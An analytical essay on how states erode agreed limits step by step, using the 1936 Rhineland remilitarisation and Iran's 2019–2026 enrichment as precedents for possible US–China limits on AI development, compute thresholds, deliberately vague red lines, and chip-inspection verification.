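The Chinese companies that copied Claude or rented American chips in Malaysia were getting around limits that Americans had set. No international limit covers what a laboratory in California builds, because states may arm as they please unless they agree otherwise. If the United States and China agreed to restrict AI, each would gain a say in what the other does at home, and could then lose it a little at a time. France lost its say over German troops this way in the 1930s, and Western governments lost theirs over Iranian uranium after 2019.

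### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine, or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. The land was German, but the demilitarised zone protected France and its allies, because the French army could march into Germany's industrial heartland if Germany attacked one of its eastern neighbours. At Locarno in 1925 Germany accepted the zone again, this time voluntarily. Britain and Italy guaranteed it, but they promised immediate help only against a "flagrant" breach, and any lesser breach would go to the League of Nations.

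On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarised Rhineland, only about 3,000 of whom crossed the Rhine. He blamed a pact between France and the Soviet Union, and offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact the same day. French generals greatly overestimated the German force. A few weeks before an election, they told their ministers that they could not expel it without mobilising the country. Lord Lothian, a British politician, is said to have said that the Germans were only going into their own back garden. The League of Nations' council found that Germany had broken the Versailles and Locarno treaties, but did nothing more.

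An American could say much the same about a data centre in Texas. Lothian was wrong in law, because Germany had signed away its right to station soldiers in the Rhineland, but few people in Britain wanted to fight over where Germany kept its own army. Similarly, an AI treaty might give China a legal objection to the data centre without persuading any other country to care.

Hitler's move into the Rhineland was a large and obvious step, but it counts as slicing because it was part of a series. He had brought back conscription a year earlier, also against the treaty, and he took Austria two years later. Once Germany had fortified its western border, France could no longer easily invade to help Czechoslovakia or Poland. Hitler reportedly admitted afterwards that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched.

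### Iran's enrichment, 2019–2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in the form of a gas compound, and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need less than 5 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90. In return for the limits, Iran got relief from sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, but Iran kept to the limits for another year.

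On 1 July 2019 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had passed the limit by about one per cent. A week later they confirmed that Iran was enriching beyond 3.67 per cent, and it soon reached about 4.5 per cent. Iran raised enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April.

Iran announced most of these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if it got the economic benefits it had been promised, so it was using slices partly as compellence. It also argued that the United States had broken the agreement first. Such justifications would be even easier to make under an AI agreement between two countries that both have leading laboratories, since each could present its own breach as a response to the other's.

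The limits were exact and the inspectors caught the first breach at once, but no government wanted to start a crisis over two kilograms of uranium. The strongest penalty in the agreement was a "snapback", which would restore all the UN's earlier sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered it only in August 2025, six years after the first breach. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

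The percentages were also a poor guide to the size of each step. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The step from 20 to 60 is the largest in percentage points, but it takes less than a tenth of the work.

Iran also cut back the inspections in slices. In February 2021 it stopped allowing short-notice inspections, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

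The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That estimate dates from the day the bombing started, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how large the stock is or where it is. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

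Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. It has asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes wrecked the known plants but also ended the inspections that had shown the attackers what Iran had. A country that bombed its rival's data centres could likewise lose track of the rival's remaining chips and models.

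### Looking for the gap

A challenger who wants to avoid war looks for something to take that the defender's red line does not clearly cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a border nobody had settled precisely. He describes a crisis as a search for ways to advance without attacking.

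One of his cases is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviet Union about flights to West Berlin, but none about roads and railways. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways without firing on anyone. The Americans and British then flew supplies in, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot down the planes.

Stating the line more clearly does not necessarily help. In slides from a later talk, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and suggests that tripwires often work better. A tripwire is a small force that the challenger would have to attack to advance. He warns that setting one up can itself be a provocation.

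### At what percentage should a rival act?

MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, covers only fully autonomous research, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. Research becomes automated gradually, so there is a wide grey area between the two. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised the work. A company that kept one scientist to approve the AI's plans each week could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, even if the scientist never changed anything.

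China could choose a lower figure as its limit, but it would first have to decide what to measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, while the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic had also tested whether Claude could choose the next step as well as a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's success rate at 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April. Anthropic had passed 50 per cent in writing code and choosing next steps, but was only about halfway there in leading research.

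Even if China settled on the share of research that AI leads, it would need to know how much a given share speeds up the work. In a simple case, AI would do its share instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the work in uranium enrichment comes at low percentages, whereas most of the acceleration in this example comes at the very end. If China acted at 50 per cent, it would be attacking a company for working twice as fast as before. If it waited until 99 per cent, the company would be doing a year's research in less than four days, and China might be too late.

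It might not have long to choose, either. Suppose the share follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, passing through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. It would then reach 50 per cent in October 2026, 90 per cent around the end of January 2027 and 99 per cent about four months later. This is not a forecast, because two points do not establish a curve and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But even the 21 months Iran took to go from its first breach to 60 per cent enrichment did not give its opponents enough time to agree on a response.

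No percentage looks like a good limit. MIRI argues that a rival who waits for automated researchers has waited about as long as it can, because the same systems could quickly start building a decisive weapon. A limit on what models can do also has problems, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended this, and developers can add abilities after testing. MIRI therefore prefers limits that apply much earlier, on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in data centres.

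### Lines drawn in computing power

Lawmakers already set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose risks to society as a whole, and gives its developer extra duties. Laws in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer above these thresholds has to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents to regulators. These laws create no obligations to China, so an American company that passes 10²⁶ hasn't taken anything from China.

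*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty whose parties would accept pre-emptive action in advance, would make such numbers binding on states. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those above 10²², and require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a country would gain little from hiding one cluster that small.

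The larger problem is that a fixed limit grows more permissive as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. The draft treaty would then allow it, and nobody would have crossed the line. Something like this may already be happening to the American laws, since Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

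The parties could lower the limit every few years, but each reduction would need a new negotiation, and the country with the better algorithms would have the least reason to agree. To avoid this, the draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Inspectors would find this research much harder to check than chips, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers.

An exact limit also lets developers know how far they can go, as the export limits did for Nvidia. A company might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and continue a month later under another name. California's law addresses this by counting later training together with the original run.

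### The case for leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. They point out that courts manage with words like "reasonable", and that tax law, which relies on precise rules, is unusually fragile. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they think governments could start with a rough limit and clarify it through talks.

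The power grid example is weaker than it looks. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and communications companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The vague threat did not keep the hackers out, though it may have deterred them from switching anything off.

Delaney gives the example of NATO's airspace. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it expected no punishment at all. That is probably true, but Russia has tested the limit anyway. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, where NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace and flew home unharmed.

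An occasional harsh response might still discourage probing. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares it to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Turkey did something like this in November 2015, when it shot down a Russian bomber that it said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Russia imposed sanctions on Turkey but did not retaliate militarily. The American government might likewise hold back if it thought China could sabotage a laboratory over something minor.

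The danger is that the challenger guesses wrong. Suppose an American company has automated 26 per cent of its research, and thinks China's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 26 and 100 per cent. Automating another five percentage points would carry a 7 per cent risk of an attack, and continuing to 60 per cent would bring the total risk to 46 per cent. If China had announced a limit of 60 per cent and the company had believed it, the company could have stopped at 59 per cent without risking an attack. The vague limit may stop a cautious company earlier than the clear one would, but a company or government determined to win may continue and end up in a conflict that neither country wanted.

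In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a line of defence in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, and within days President Truman sent American forces to fight. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but the planners of the invasion misjudged the American response. MIRI makes a similar point about AI, that uncertainty might make governments cautious or might lead them to assume the worst and strike first.

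Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja all expect early, low-level sabotage to correct such misjudgements. Delaney thinks it would also leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

Iran's response to sabotage is discouraging. In November 2020 assassins killed the scientist who had led its past weapons work, and Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. The sabotage made the objection clear enough, but Iran responded with larger steps. MIRI reports a similar pattern from tabletop exercises about AI, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both continued at a slower pace.

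### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

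*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). A week after the speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, and it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to trigger one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

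Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

The closest thing to a limit concerns the use of military AI, not its development. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These rules differ, since drones that pick their own targets in a small border clash would break the first but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague, and could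 cover an officer who approves a thousand targets with one click. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is harder to slice, because a missile launch can't be divided into small steps. It is just as hard to check, since inspectors would need to see how a rival's nuclear command works.

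So far, neither country has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Catching a small breach

If they did agree on limits, each would want to verify that the other was keeping to them. Delaney thinks any stable arrangement depends on verification, because a government that cannot check its rival is under pressure to break the agreement first. MAIM proposes using the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in. MIRI thinks this is circular, because China cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot detect, and without a credible threat it may never get the inspectors.

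The two governments would therefore have to want inspections for their own reasons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said the world should have the option of a verifiable pause in AI development. A company that fears its competitors will cheat also has some reason to support inspections.

The IAEA has long experience with slicing. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a lot of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. To catch protracted diversion, inspectors keep a running account of all the material that enters and leaves a plant and compare it with what is there, so that many small thefts show up as one large gap.

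Inspectors could do something similar with chips. Suppose a country has registered a million advanced chips, and inspectors check a random sample to confirm that each is where it should be and being used for permitted work. If the country has diverted 1 per cent of them, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has diverted only 0.1 per cent, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance, which is still practical. Those 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The smallest diversions are therefore the hardest to catch but also the least dangerous, at least until better algorithms let a country do more with a thousand chips.

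Random checks would not find chips that the country never registered. To find those, inspectors would need sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips, and the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, a right that Iran withdrew from its inspectors in 2021. They would also have to look for fast connections between registered sites, so that a country could not split one large training run among many small data centres.

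Inspectors who live at the data centres might also serve as a tripwire of the kind Altman recommends. A government that wanted to break out would have to expel them first, and everyone would notice. Iran avoided a single conspicuous step like this by removing the cameras and ending the short-notice visits separately. An agreement would have to treat lost access as a breach in itself, even if the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

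The share of research that AI does is much harder to check, since METR could not measure it confidently at Anthropic even with the company's help. Limiting the number of chips that run AI researchers might work instead. But inspectors would have to distinguish those chips from the ones serving customers, without seeing the company's secrets or its customers' data.

An agreement would also need penalties small enough to use for minor breaches. If inspectors found 1,000 unregistered chips, for example, the country might have to shut down 2,000 others for a year and accept more frequent visits. Other governments could impose that without much fear of a crisis, so they would not have to choose between ignoring the breach and abandoning the agreement.
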